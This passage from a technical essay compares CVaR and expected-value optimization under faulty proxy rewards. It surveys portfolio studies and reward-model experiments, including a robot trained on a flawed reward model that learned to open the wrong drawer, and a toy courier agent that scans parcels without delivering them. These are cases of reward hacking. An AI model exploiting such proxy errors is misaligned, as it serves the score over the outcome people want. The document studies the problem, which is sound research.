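where b is the cutoff for the worst α share, as El Karoui, Lim and Vahn (2011) show in *Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization*. For normally distributed scores, this is about 2.5 times the standard error of the mean at α = 0.05 and 4.6 times at α = 0.01. Suppose a hundred equally good policies have 1,000 recorded outcomes each, with a standard deviation of 1. An agent that selects by the mean will overestimate the winner's mean by about 0.08. An agent that selects by CVaR at α = 0.05 will overestimate the winner's CVaR by about 0.20.

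### Perceived and true CVaR in portfolio choice

The best evidence comes from portfolio choice, because researchers can simulate a market whose true CVaR they know. They usually state CVaR as a loss, so lower is better, and many call it expected shortfall.

Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn (2009), in *Fragility of CVaR in portfolio optimization*, simulated three markets, each with five assets modelled on stock indices. In the first, returns were normally distributed. In the other two, each month had a 5% chance of a shock that hit all five assets together, with losses that had an exponential tail in one market and a heavier power-law tail in the other. They generated 50 histories for each market. For each history, they found the portfolio with the lowest CVaR estimated from that history alone, and called this estimate the perceived CVaR. They then calculated the portfolio's true CVaR from the model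 that had generated the history.

Some of the gap between the two figures would exist without optimization, because the standard estimate of CVaR is slightly too low in small samples. To separate this bias from the effect of selection, Lim and colleagues also drew random portfolios in the normal market. Their estimated CVaR was slightly too low, but the estimates for optimized portfolios were generally much further below the true values. With 50 months of data and no return target, the optimized portfolios' perceived CVaR ranged from 165 to 380 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a month, and their true CVaR from 465 to 723.

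At α = 0.01, the level used in the main comparison, the tail of a 50-month sample contains only half an observation, so the estimated CVaR is the portfolio's loss in its worst month. An investor who minimizes this estimate gets a portfolio whose worst month happened to be mild.

The next table shows the results when the investor has 50 months of data, knows the true average returns and wants an expected return of 40 basis points a month. The last column is for an investor who minimizes estimated variance instead. All figures are in basis points a month.

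| Market | Perceived CVaR | True CVaR | True CVaR when minimizing variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 171 to 588 | 621 to 942 | 613 to 691 |
| Exponential loss tail | 1,053 to 4,957 | 2,736 to 10,610 | 2,721 to 2,992 |
| Power-law loss tail | 469 to 916 | 1,123 to 1,778 | 1,110 to 1,242 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that heavier tails make the problem worse. The range of true CVaR was wider in both markets with shocks than in the normal market, but it was 12 times as wide in the exponential market as in the power-law market, which has the heavier tail. Tail heaviness alone is therefore not enough to predict how severe the problem is.

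Minimizing variance gave more reliable results in all three markets. In the market with normally distributed returns, the same portfolio has the lowest variance and the lowest CVaR for a given expected return, so minimizing CVaR did worse there because of estimation error. Variance is easier to estimate because every month contributes to it.

CVaR minimizers compare better with variance minimizers when there is more data. In the power-law market with no return target, 50 months of data gave a true CVaR of 990 to 2,151 for variance minimizers and 1,043 to 2,758 for CVaR minimizers. With 400 months, the range was 980 to 1,580 for variance minimizers and 988 to 1,177 for CVaR minimizers, which had become much more reliable. In the exponential market with 400 months, variance minimizers all had a true CVaR between 2,339 and 2,376, while some CVaR minimizers had one as low as 2,194.

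Variance is an imperfect proxy for CVaR when losses have a heavier tail than gains. An investor with little data may do better with a proxy that is easy to estimate, but the proxy's fixed error matters more as the data grow. In finance the data rarely grow enough. Four hundred months is over 33 years, but Lim and colleagues note that risk managers seldom use data more than five years old because markets change.

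### False arbitrage

Kondor, Pafka and Nagy (2005), in *Noise sensitivity of portfolio selection under various risk measures*, found a more extreme failure. They simulated investors who could sell short, meaning sell assets they had borrowed. In some histories no portfolio had the lowest CVaR, because the estimated risk could fall without limit.

Suppose asset A returned 3% and then 1% in two months, while asset B returned 2% and then −1%. An investor who put twice her capital into A and sold short B worth her capital would have gained 4% and 3%. If she had put ten times her capital into A and sold short nine times her capital in B, she would have gained 12% and 19%. Over these two months, her worst return looks better as the bet grows. But if B returns 2% in the third month and A returns nothing, the larger bet loses 18%.

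Kondor and Varga-Haszonits (2008), in *Feasibility of Portfolio Optimization under Coherent Risk Measures*, prove that this happens with every coherent risk measure, a class that includes CVaR. Let u and v be two portfolios of equal cost, and suppose u did better than v in every recorded period. Buying u and selling v short costs nothing and never lost money in the record, so its estimated risk is negative. Adding this position a times to any portfolio w gives

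risk(w + a(u − v)) ≤ risk(w) + a · risk(u − v)

The right-hand side falls without limit as a grows. The proof makes no assumption about the distribution of returns. The apparent riskless profit is a false arbitrage, because u may do worse than v in the next sample.

If only the single worst period counts and returns follow an elliptical distribution, the probability that N assets observed for T periods have a best portfolio is

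2^(−(T − 1)) · Σ C(T − 1, k), summed over k from N − 1 to T − 1

where C(T − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from T − 1. With ten assets, the optimization fails in 79% of samples with 15 periods, 32% with 20 and 1.2% with 30. For very large portfolios, the change is abrupt: it almost always fails with fewer than two periods per asset and almost always succeeds with more. Lim and colleagues had ten periods or more per asset, so false arbitrage is very unlikely to explain their results in the normal market.

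Averaging over a larger share of outcomes makes this failure more common. As α rises, ordinary gains enter the average, and the estimated risk can be negative even for a position that sometimes lost money. At α = 1, the agent maximizes the estimated mean, and without a limit on positions it will always bet as much as possible on the asset with the highest average return in the sample. CVaR is thus less prone to unlimited bets than expected value. It looks fragile in these studies because they compare it with variance, which can't fall below zero and counts both large gains and large losses as risk.

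In *Estimation Error of Expected Shortfall*, Kondor (2014) suggests that investors should perhaps worry about big wins as well as big losses. He calls the American housing bubble a large-scale example of investors taking huge positions based on a false arbitrage. The example is an analogy rather than evidence, since he doesn't trace the bubble to the use of CVaR.

A ban on short selling keeps the positions finite, but the investor still puts as much as the rules allow into whichever assets happened to do best in the sample. In the next sample other assets do best, and the portfolio changes completely. Kondor and colleagues conclude that such limits hide the instability without removing it.

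CVaR gives an agent no reason to distrust either a reliable exploit or an asset that beat the others in every recorded period.

### How much data a CVaR optimizer needs

In *Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall*, Caccioli, Kondor and Papp (2015) calculated how many observations an investor needs to get close to the best portfolio. They measured the error as the percentage by which the chosen portfolio's true CVaR exceeds the lowest possible. They assumed independent normal returns and no limit on short selling, and set α at 0.025, the level that banking regulators had proposed.

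The table gives the number of observations needed for 100 assets. The variance figures follow from a formula in the 2005 paper by Kondor and colleagues, in which the chosen portfolio's risk is on average 1/√(1 − N/T) times the lowest possible, where N is the number of assets and T the number of observations.

| What the investor minimizes | Observations for a 10% error | Observations for a 5% error |
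|---|---|---|
| CVaR estimated directly from past returns | 3,500 | 7,200 |
| CVaR of a normal distribution fitted to past returns | 682 | about 1,300 |
| Variance | 576 | 1,076 |

At one observation per day, 3,500 observations take 14 years to collect and 7,200 take almost 29. Raising α to 0.1 roughly halves the number needed for a 10% error, to 1,700.

Fitting a normal distribution helps because every observation then contributes to the estimate of the tail. But the returns in this calculation are normal. In a market with occasional crashes, assuming normal returns would still reduce the data needed, but the estimate would be wrong. Even when the assumption is correct, *The instability of downside risk measures* (Varga-Haszonits and Kondor, 2008) finds that fitting a distribution makes false arbitrage less likely but doesn't eliminate it.

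Caccioli and colleagues observe that the investor's estimate of CVaR looks most encouraging where it is most misleading. As the number of observations per asset falls towards the point where optimization fails, the estimate shrinks to zero while the true CVaR grows without limit.

*How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* (Besbes and Rieger, 2026) analyses another way that learning from limited data can worsen CVaR. Suppose one policy always scores 0, and another scores −10 with probability 5% and 10 otherwise. At α = 0.1, both have a CVaR of 0. Now suppose a firm has many branches, and chance differences in their data lead half to adopt the first policy and half the second. Across the firm, 2.5% of outcomes score −10 and half score 0, so the worst tenth averages −2.5. The firm therefore has a CVaR of −2.5, even though every branch chose a policy with the best available CVaR.

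An average has no such penalty, because the firm's mean is the average of the branches' means. Besbes and Rieger distinguish the penalty from the optimizer's curse, which is an overoptimistic estimate, because the penalty is a difference between true risks. In their numerical examples, the penalty made up about 74% to 97% of the total shortfall compared with a decision-maker who knew the true distribution. It usually shrinks as data accumulate, but it can persist if several policies are equally good and the data never determine which one to use.

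### Regularized and robust versions of CVaR

The usual reply to these results is that nobody should optimize an estimate without regularization, which adds a penalty or constraint to discourage extreme choices. *Optimal Liquidation Strategies Regularize Portfolio Selection* (2010) shows that a penalty on the squares of the holdings prevents the estimated risk from falling without limit. A penalty on their absolute sizes only makes such a fall less likely, according to *Lp regularized portfolio optimization* (2014).

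The example with assets A and B shows why. Once the investor has at least three times her capital in A, each further unit improves her worst month by one percentage point. A penalty on absolute size also grows at a constant rate, so if that rate is too low, she keeps increasing the bet. A squared penalty grows at an increasing rate, so it eventually outweighs any constant gain. If the penalty is 0.05 times the sum of the squared holdings, she stops at 5.5 times her capital in A. A penalty can therefore keep the bet finite but still leave it reckless, as this one is with only two months of data behind it.

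El Karoui and colleagues designed a penalty for estimation error. It excludes portfolios whose estimated mean or CVaR is too uncertain, judging by how much the data behind each estimate vary. They tested it on ten simulated stocks with 250 days of returns and α = 0.05, which leaves 12.5 observations in the tail. Without the penalty, portfolios with an expected return of 0.1% a day had true CVaRs from 1.3% to 4%.

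In a normal market and in a heavier-tailed elliptical one, the penalty improved results on average and made them less variable, but minimizing variance did better still. In a market with occasional shared crashes, the penalized method gave the best average results, and minimizing variance was no better than minimizing the raw estimate of CVaR. So minimizing variance works well when the distribution is symmetric, and a penalized CVaR is more useful when bad outcomes have different causes from ordinary ones.

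Robust optimization instead assumes that the estimate is wrong by some amount and optimizes for the worst case. *Robust portfolio techniques for mitigating the fragility of CVaR minimization* (Gotoh, Shinozaki and Takeda, 2013) shows that this is equivalent to adding a penalty to the estimated risk. A simplified version that models returns with a few common factors achieved a lower CVaR with less trading than minimizing the raw estimate did.

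A similar correction appears in recent work on AI. *Conformal Thinking* (2026), which concerns language models that reason within a limited computing budget, describes a search over many settings for the most efficient one that meets a limit on risk. The search can exploit settings whose measured risk is low by chance, so the method adds a margin to each measurement:

√(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

Suppose a risk between 0 and 1 is measured on n examples. If the setting was fixed in advance, its true risk exceeds the measured risk plus this margin with probability at most δ. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.039. A guarantee that covers every setting in a search of 1,000 needs a larger margin, about 0.070, because each setting is another chance for the measured risk to fall well below the true risk by chance.

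### Sampling error and a wrong definition

These remedies deal with sampling error, which is only part of the problem when the proxy is misspecified. An agent's error about a policy's true CVaR has two parts:

estimate − CVaR(V) = [estimate − CVaR(U)] + [CVaR(U) − CVaR(V)]

The first part comes from limited data and shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The second comes from the definition of the proxy and stays the same however many outcomes the agent observes. Selection favours policies where the sum of the two is large, so the agent exploits both in the same way.

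In the earlier example of a hundred equally good policies with 1,000 outcomes each, the CVaR estimates at α = 0.05 have a standard error of about 0.08. If the definition of the proxy adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each policy's CVaR, the winner's CVaR looks about 1.27 too high. With unlimited data, it would still look about 1.25 too high.

The portfolio results therefore support the claim that optimizing CVaR selects for errors in CVaR, but their numbers are of little use for predicting how large those errors will be when the goal is misdefined. They also don't show that an expected-value maximizer would do better, because the studies by Lim and colleagues and by the Kondor group mainly compare CVaR with variance.

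Regularization also works in part against exploits of a proxy. A penalty on distance from a base policy keeps an agent from committing fully to an option that looks too good, for whatever reason. The right strength for the penalty is hard to choose. El Karoui and colleagues suggest testing different strengths on data that the optimizer hasn't used, which works for sampling error because a lucky portfolio loses its advantage on new data. But an exploit keeps its advantage when the same proxy scores the new data, so this test would favour a penalty weak enough to allow the exploit.

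The courier firm would have the same difficulty checking its choice. If it tries the lucky hurried plan on another 100 deliveries, it has a 95% chance of losing at least one parcel and seeing that the first trial was misleading. If it chose to scan parcels at the depot instead, each of the next million deliveries will also score 8, although its true value will still be −12.

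## What experiments show about the two ends of the reward scale

To find out where a proxy's errors lie, an experiment must record both the proxy's score and a separate measure of the true value for each outcome. Many studies of reward models record only the score, so they can measure how often extreme scores occur but not how many of them are wrong.

### The tails of reward-model scores

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have the heavy tails that would be a problem according to their theorems. They used two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 short texts generated by the language model Llama 7B-chat.

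One of their tests was the Hill estimator, which averages the logarithms of the ratios of the k highest scores to the (k+1)th highest. If the tail falls as 1/x^a, this average settles near 1/a over a range of k. For the Llama texts it never settled, and the scores looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to interpret. The estimate was about 0.20 over part of the range, which would mean a tail falling as 1/x⁵, but it fluctuated elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the Llama texts because a chat model is a more realistic base policy than random tokens.

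Random samples seldom reach the far end of a tail, so they also ran a search that repeatedly replaced tokens to raise Starling's score. The best text it found scored 2.24, but Llama was extremely unlikely to produce it. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, and its mean score would be only about 0.026 higher than Llama's. With the same divergence, a policy could instead produce only the highest-scoring 1 in about 630,000 of Llama's ordinary texts. The search therefore found nothing like the exploits in the theorems, which raise the mean score a lot with little KL divergence, though it covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

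Kwa and colleagues concluded that the scores are consistent with light tails, which suggests that the errors have light tails too. This inference can fail if the true value and the error are both heavy-tailed and cancel out. They consider this unusual, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang observed that missed disasters can cause it. The tests also looked only for a heavy upper tail. The scores of the Llama texts were skewed left, so their longer tail was at the low end, which determines CVaR.

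Zhang, Li and colleagues also compared Rényi and KL penalties under token-based attacks on the reward. As with their transformed rewards, Rényi penalties gave better agreement between the proxy and a stronger reward model than KL penalties did. Because the researchers deliberately created both the transformed rewards and the attacks, the results don't show how often ordinary reward models have heavy-tailed errors.

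### Accuracy among strong and ordinary answers

*Chasing the Tail* measured how accurate one proxy was at two levels of answer quality. The proxy was a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria, weighted from 1 to 3, for each prompt. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, a smaller model checked which criteria an answer met, and the score was the weighted share of criteria met. GPT-4.1's preference between two answers served as the true objective.

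Zhang and colleagues refined the rubrics by showing GPT-4.1 two answers and asking it for criteria that tell them apart. They compared pairs from a "good" model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with pairs from a "great" one, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also repeated the process on the highest-scoring answers, either from the great model or from a more varied group of strong models.

Accuracy is how often the rubric preferred the same answer as GPT-4.1 on 1,000 prompts. The strong answers came from Qwen3-8B and the ordinary ones from Qwen3-8B-Base, a weaker version of the same model. The weaker model was then trained on each set of rubrics, and GPT-4.1 compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B. The last four columns of the table give the share of these comparisons that the trained model won.

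| Pairs used to refine the rubric | Accuracy, strong answers | Accuracy, ordinary answers | Wins, selected general prompts | Wins, chatbot-arena prompts | Wins, health | Wins, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 66.2% | 31.3% | 29.7% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 33.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 36.8% | 33.1% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
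| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 38.7% | 34.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 39.7% | 35.1% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

Every rubric was 20 to 26 percentage points less accurate for strong answers than for ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues counted ties as errors, and two strong answers can easily meet the same criteria, so accuracy below 50% doesn't mean that the rubrics did worse than guessing. A tie gives the model no reason to improve, but it does less harm than a wrong ranking, which rewards the worse answer. The ordinary answers were typical of a base model, so the comparison doesn't show how well the rubrics recognize disastrous answers.

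The fairest test of whether accuracy matters more at the top of the reward scale compares using one good pair with using one great pair. Using the great pair raised accuracy by 3.6 points for strong answers and lowered it by 1.2 points for ordinary ones. The trained model then won more often in all four settings, by 0.3 to 4.1 points. This supports the view that errors at the top do more harm.

The last two rows fit that view less well. Adding diversity lowered accuracy for strong answers and raised it for ordinary ones, yet the win rates still went up. Both changes in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. The experiment also had no version with four good pairs, so the larger gains from four great pairs may come partly from the number of pairs.

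Better rubrics also delayed overoptimization. When Zhang and colleagues trained for longer on health and finance questions, models trained with the initial rubrics or rubrics refined once peaked early and then got worse quickly. Models trained with rubrics refined using four diverse pairs kept their gains for much longer. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the answers, which could have biased the results, but scores on two separate benchmarks with criteria from experts followed the same pattern. In the main training runs, replacing the initial rubrics with those refined using four diverse pairs raised the health score from 0.300 to 0.351 and the finance score from 0.269 to 0.302.

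The two kinds of pairs also led to different criteria. In health, great pairs more often led GPT-4.1 to split a complex criterion into parts or to require better evidence. For instance, one new criterion for a patient with serious symptoms required the answer to say that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis. Good pairs accounted for more of the corrections and more of the penalties for mistakes. Such penalties could matter more to an agent that maximizes CVaR, but Zhang and colleagues trained only for average reward.

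### A robot's high-scoring failures

The reward errors in *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) are easier to check because a simulator records what the robot did. The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. A reward model called Robometer used eight camera images to estimate the probability that the robot had succeeded. Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

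The next table shows the percentage-point change in each outcome after training. In the third row, the reward is the simulator's own record of the task.

| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Judged by success rate alone, training on Robometer would appear to have worked. The result also held on a physical robot. Over 120 trials for each reward, policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer 24.2% of the time, compared with 10.0% for policies trained on the simulator's record and 8.3% for the original policy.

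Robometer's overall accuracy concealed the problem. A random success had an 85% chance of scoring above a random failure. But its chance of scoring above a wrong-drawer failure was only 54%, little better than a coin toss. Wrong-drawer failures made up about 17% of all failures, which implies that a success outscored the other failures about 91% of the time:

0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85

In most of those other failures the robot made little progress, so Robometer's low scores for them were correct. Its mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 over all attempts, so the other failures averaged about 0.18. Robometer's low scores mostly went to real failures, and its serious errors were among the high scores.

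Luo and colleagues explain the result with the same exponential weights as in *Chasing the Tail*. For an outcome c with probability p(c), the effect of slightly stronger optimization, starting from the original policy, is

d ln p(c) / d(1/β) = E[U | c] − E[U]

An outcome therefore becomes more common if its mean score is above the overall mean. Successes and wrong-drawer failures both averaged about 0.3 above it, so training made both more common and low-scoring failures less common. A wrong-drawer failure didn't have to outscore a success to become more common. With much stronger optimization, the highest-scoring outcomes dominate. In a simpler version of the experiment, one training method concentrated on the highest-scoring behaviour, and the success rate fell as wrong-drawer failures replaced successes.

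The rule needs only a sample of attempts from the original policy, so researchers can use it to anticipate problems before training. Luo and colleagues tried it on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore another cube beside it. The original policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the wrong cube competed directly with stacking the right one. In one of three arrangements, Robometer gave wrong stacks a higher mean score (0.67) than right ones (0.55). Training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% of attempts in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two. The team used the rule in nine studies and predicted correctly in all of them, including seven in which they made the prediction before training.

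They also corrected the error by moving every object that the instruction didn't name back to its starting place in the simulator after each attempt, then using Robometer to score new images of the scene. On the drawer task, success then rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. This is strong evidence that the inflated scores caused the problem, because the reward model and the training method stayed the same.

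Robometer also underrated about a quarter of the successes in one set of attempts. Its developers recommend ending an attempt once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6, but only 73% of successes passed that threshold, compared with 89% of wrong-drawer failures. Luo and colleagues didn't measure how much harm these low scores did, and they trained every policy to maximize expected reward. Maximizing CVaR would also have favored opening the wrong drawer, since that scored far better than making little progress.

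### What the lowest scores contain

There is less evidence about the low end. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) provides some, because it uses a score cutoff to count bad outputs. The first reward model gave most texts scores between −5 and 5. The researchers read a selection of outputs and set the cutoff at −5 because most outputs below it were extremely bad. Nonsense and irrelevant text usually scored low too, but above the cutoff. For a second reward model, whose scores ran from about −10 to 10, they chose −7.

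This suggests that the very lowest scores contain few false alarms. The evidence is weak because Zhao and colleagues gave no error rates and chose the cutoffs to produce this result. The outcomes that determine CVaR could also extend well above such a cutoff and include both harmful text and nonsense. Zhao and colleagues accept that their cutoffs miss some undesirable outputs, but they didn't count them.

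In ordinary reinforcement learning, a language model learns from its own outputs, so it has fewer chances to learn to avoid bad ones as they become rare. To find more of them, Zhao and colleagues train a second model to produce outputs that the reward model scores badly, then reduce the main model's probability of producing those outputs. Like CVaR training, this method puts extra weight on the lower tail.

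In a small test, a language model completed the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and a toxicity classifier supplied the reward. An output counted as bad, whatever its reward, if it contained a word from a list of mostly swear words. The outputs were short enough to calculate the total probability of a bad one exactly. Ordinary training reduced this probability quickly, then made little further progress. The new method reduced it much further, with almost the same average reward.

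The word list is an independent check, and it shows that reducing the number of lowest-scoring outputs can remove outputs that really are bad. But swear words are easy for a toxicity classifier to recognize. In the larger tests, with models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters, the method gave a better trade-off between average reward and the share of outputs below the cutoff. Those tests used the same reward model for training and to classify outputs as bad, so they could not reveal its errors.

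### Risk-averse fine-tuning of language models

Two studies trained language models on CVaR itself. The first, *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025), trained models to continue movie reviews in a positive tone and online comments without toxicity. At each training step, the model produced 128 continuations. It learned from all of them at first, but the researchers gradually discarded the higher-scoring ones until it learned only from the worst 40% for movie reviews (α = 0.4) and the worst 20% for Wikipedia comments (α = 0.2). Each batch contained many prompts, so the worst continuations could come mainly from the most difficult prompts.

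They compared this with standard training on the average reward. The table gives the results for the two experiments where they reported averages over all test prompts and over the most negative or toxic ones. Higher scores are better.

| Task and model | All prompts, standard | All prompts, risk-averse | Worst prompts, standard | Worst prompts, risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 1.01 | 1.24 | −1.51 | −1.11 |
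| Toxic web text, GPT-2 (117 million) | 4.29 | 4.58 | 2.44 | 2.83 |

Risk-averse training also did better on the worst prompts in the other two experiments. With GPT-2, it raised the score from −1.16 to −0.44 for movie reviews and from 1.69 to 2.06 for Wikipedia comments. These figures measure a model's usual performance on difficult prompts, not the CVaR of its outputs.

The average score over all prompts also rose, which is surprising because standard training maximizes that average. It may have risen because the risk-averse models moved further from the original model. Consistent with this, they assigned slightly lower probability to a fixed set of human-written text than the standard models did. Reducing α from 0.4 to 0.2 on movie reviews also raised the average score and worsened the fit to human text. If this explanation is right, part of the benefit came from stronger optimization,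 not from the emphasis on bad outcomes.

Chaudhary and colleagues judged sentiment and toxicity with the same classifiers that had supplied the training reward. Their results therefore show that CVaR training can improve the lower tail of the proxy, but not that it improves the true objective. In one of their examples, a review calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off at "The acting". The risk-averse model continues with "was fantastic and I loved". The classifier scores this much higher than the standard model's continuation, although the praise makes no sense in that review. The researchers did check the variety and length of the outputs, and found no sign that the model was just repeating positive words.

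In the second study, Liu and colleagues compared several levels of α. Besides their adjustable model, they trained separate models of 70 million parameters at fixed levels, using the method of Chaudhary and colleagues. The next table gives the CVaR of the reward at four levels for the most risk-averse of these separate models, trained at α = 0.1, and for one trained at α = 0.9, which is close to maximizing the average. The scales differ between tasks, but higher is always better.

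| Task | α in training | CVaR at 0.2 | CVaR at 0.4 | CVaR at 0.6 | CVaR at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful answers | 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Avoiding harmful answers | 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| Positive movie reviews | 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Positive movie reviews | 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Avoiding toxic text | 0.1 | −0.105 | −0.098 | −0.092 | −0.086 |
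| Avoiding toxic text | 0.9 | −0.292 | −0.191 | −0.121 | −0.094 |

The risk-averse model's worst outcomes were better on all three tasks. On movie reviews, it did worse at α = 0.8, where CVaR is close to the average. We would expect this trade-off, but results on this task varied so much between training runs that the difference could be chance. On the other two tasks, it scored higher at every level of α.

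These scores again come from the reward models used in training. Liu and colleagues also asked a separate language model, Gemma 4, to rate the safety of answers from 0 to 10. On the harmfulness task, the original model's answers never beat those of the adjustable risk-averse model. Models trained separately for each level of α did slightly better than the adjustable one, winning 52% to 56% of comparisons.

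Gemma's ratings are independent of the training reward, so they show that training made the answers safer. But this comparison didn't include a model trained on the average reward, so it can't show that risk aversion was responsible. It also measured how often one model's answer beat another's, which is weak evidence of how bad the worst answers were.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies measures the proxy's errors in both tails under both objectives. *Chasing the Tail* and *CRITICHACK* measure the true objective separately but train only for expected reward. The two studies of CVaR training compare more and less risk-averse models, but score them only with the reward models used to train them. The best evidence therefore suggests that damaging errors lie among high scores when an agent maximizes expected reward. These studies do not test whether the same errors do the most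 damage to a CVaR maximizer.

The method of Gao and colleagues, which uses a large reward model in place of the true objective, could fill the gap. Researchers could train one language model on the average proxy reward and another on its CVaR, stop both at the same KL divergence, and score their outputs with the large model. Ranking the outputs by proxy score would reveal false alarms at the bottom and exploits at the top, while ranking them by the large model's score would reveal missed disasters. The test should also include some bad outcomes that the language model can't avoid, because errors in the lower tail do little harm when the model can avoid bad outcomes.

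A large reward model may share some of the proxy's mistakes, so human judgements would be more convincing. Liu and colleagues suggest having people score several answers to each prompt and averaging the lowest scores. This would require many ratings when α is small. At α = 0.1, people would have to score ten answers to get one from the tail.

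## Which mistakes risk aversion corrects, leaves and creates

This example shows when a CVaR maximizer chooses better than an expected-value maximizer that uses the same faulty proxy. Suppose the courier firm has a delivery plan that the proxy scores accurately. Under this plan, a delivery scores 5 with probability 0.9 and 3 with probability 0.1. An agent compares this plan with four others, one at a time, and the proxy is wrong about each of the four in a different way.

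Under the lucky-glitch plan, a software fault gives 5% of deliveries a score of 100, although those parcels never arrive and have a true value of 0. The other deliveries are slow, and both score 2 and are worth 2. The reliable exploit is to scan every parcel at the depot, which now always scores 9 and is always worth 0. Under the missed-disaster plan, every delivery scores 6, but 1% contain medicine that spoils in a hot van, and these are worth −200. The rest are worth 6. Under the false-alarm plan, every delivery is worth 7, but the scanner's battery dies on 5% of them, so those score −20. The other 95% score 7.

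The table uses α = 0.1. The last two columns show what each agent chooses when the only alternative is the honest plan.

| Plan | Mean of U | CVaR of U | Mean of V | CVaR of V | Expected-value maximizer | CVaR maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 4.8 | 3 | 4.8 | 3 | | |
| Lucky glitch | 6.9 | 2 | 1.9 | 1 | Glitch (wrong) | Honest (right) |
| Reliable exploit | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | Exploit (wrong) | Exploit (wrong) |
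| Missed disaster | 6 | 6 | 3.94 | −14.6 | Disaster (wrong) | Disaster (wrong) |
| False alarm | 5.65 | −6.5 | 7 | 7 | False alarm (right) | Honest (wrong) |

CVaR corrects the mistake about the lucky glitch, because the scores of 100 don't enter the average of the worst tenth. It leaves the mistakes about the reliable exploit and the missed disaster in place, because neither plan ever gets a low score. It creates a mistake with the false alarm, because the CVaR maximizer rejects a plan whose true value is better than the honest plan's on both measures.

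If all five plans were available at once, both agents would choose the exploit. If the firm then blocked the exploit, the expected-value maximizer would switch to the lucky glitch, and the CVaR maximizer would switch to the missed disaster, which has the worst true CVaR in the table.

### What would shift the balance

The CVaR maximizer rejects the lucky glitch at any α below about 0.98 but wrongly rejects the false alarm only when α is below about 0.58, so an agent with α = 0.9 gets both right. At that level, CVaR ignores the best 10% of outcomes, which removes a glitch that affects 5% of outcomes, and it multiplies the weight of a false alarm by only 1.11.

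Mild risk aversion gives less protection if the agent can make the glitch more frequent. At α = 0.9, the CVaR maximizer chooses the glitch plan once the fault affects about 13% of deliveries, while at α = 0.1 the fault would have to affect about 90%. The KL bound for CVaR has the same trade-off, since a high CVaR requires a smaller change in behaviour as α rises.

Whether CVaR corrects the mistake also depends on the glitch plan's other deliveries. If they scored 4 and were worth 4, the plan's CVaR at α = 0.1 would be 4, and a CVaR maximizer would choose it over the honest plan, even though its true mean (3.8) and true CVaR (2) would both be worse. CVaR can also create a mistake when a reliable exploit has a modest score, as in the earlier two-policy courier example.

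The net effect then depends on how often each mistake occurs and how much true value it loses. Avoiding the lucky glitch gains 2.9 in mean true value, and rejecting the false-alarm plan loses 2.2. With these numbers, CVaR would help on average if the firm met fewer than about 1.3 false alarms for every lucky glitch. CVaR would help more if the glitch did more harm. For example, if the glitch deliveries were worth −200 each, the plan's true mean would be −8.1.

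Lucky glitches may be rare in real reward models. The wrong-drawer failures in *CRITICHACK* scored almost as well as successes on average, so they are closer to reliable exploits than to lucky glitches.

### Pessimism about the reward

An agent can avoid a reliable exploit only if it has some reason to doubt the score. An agent that is pessimistic about the reward allows for the possibility that the reward is wrong, and scores each option by a low estimate of its uncertain reward. An agent that uses CVaR over outcomes takes the reward as given and gives more weight to bad luck.

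Suppose the firm trains ten scoring models on its records. All ten agree on the honest plan's scores. Eight give the exploit, scanning at the depot, a 9, and the other two, which learned more from customer complaints, give it −10. The exploit's average score is 5.2 for every delivery, so an agent using the average would choose it whether the agent maximized the mean or the CVaR over outcomes. An agent using the lowest of the ten scores would give the exploit −10 and deliver honestly.

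Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give a formula that covers both the average and the lowest score. They imagine an adversary who can shift probability towards the lower rewards, but who pays β times the KL divergence for doing so. The resulting score for an option with uncertain reward R is

−β · ln E[exp(−R/β)]

The formula approaches the average reward as β grows and the lowest possible reward as β shrinks to zero. In the example, the exploit gets 4.9 at β = 100, 1.4 at β = 10 and −8.4 at β = 1. If the uncertainty is normally distributed, the formula reduces to the average minus the variance divided by 2β, a kind of penalty that developers already use. The ten scores are far from normally distributed, so at β = 1 the exploit gets −23.7 under this version, which is lower than any of the ten scores.

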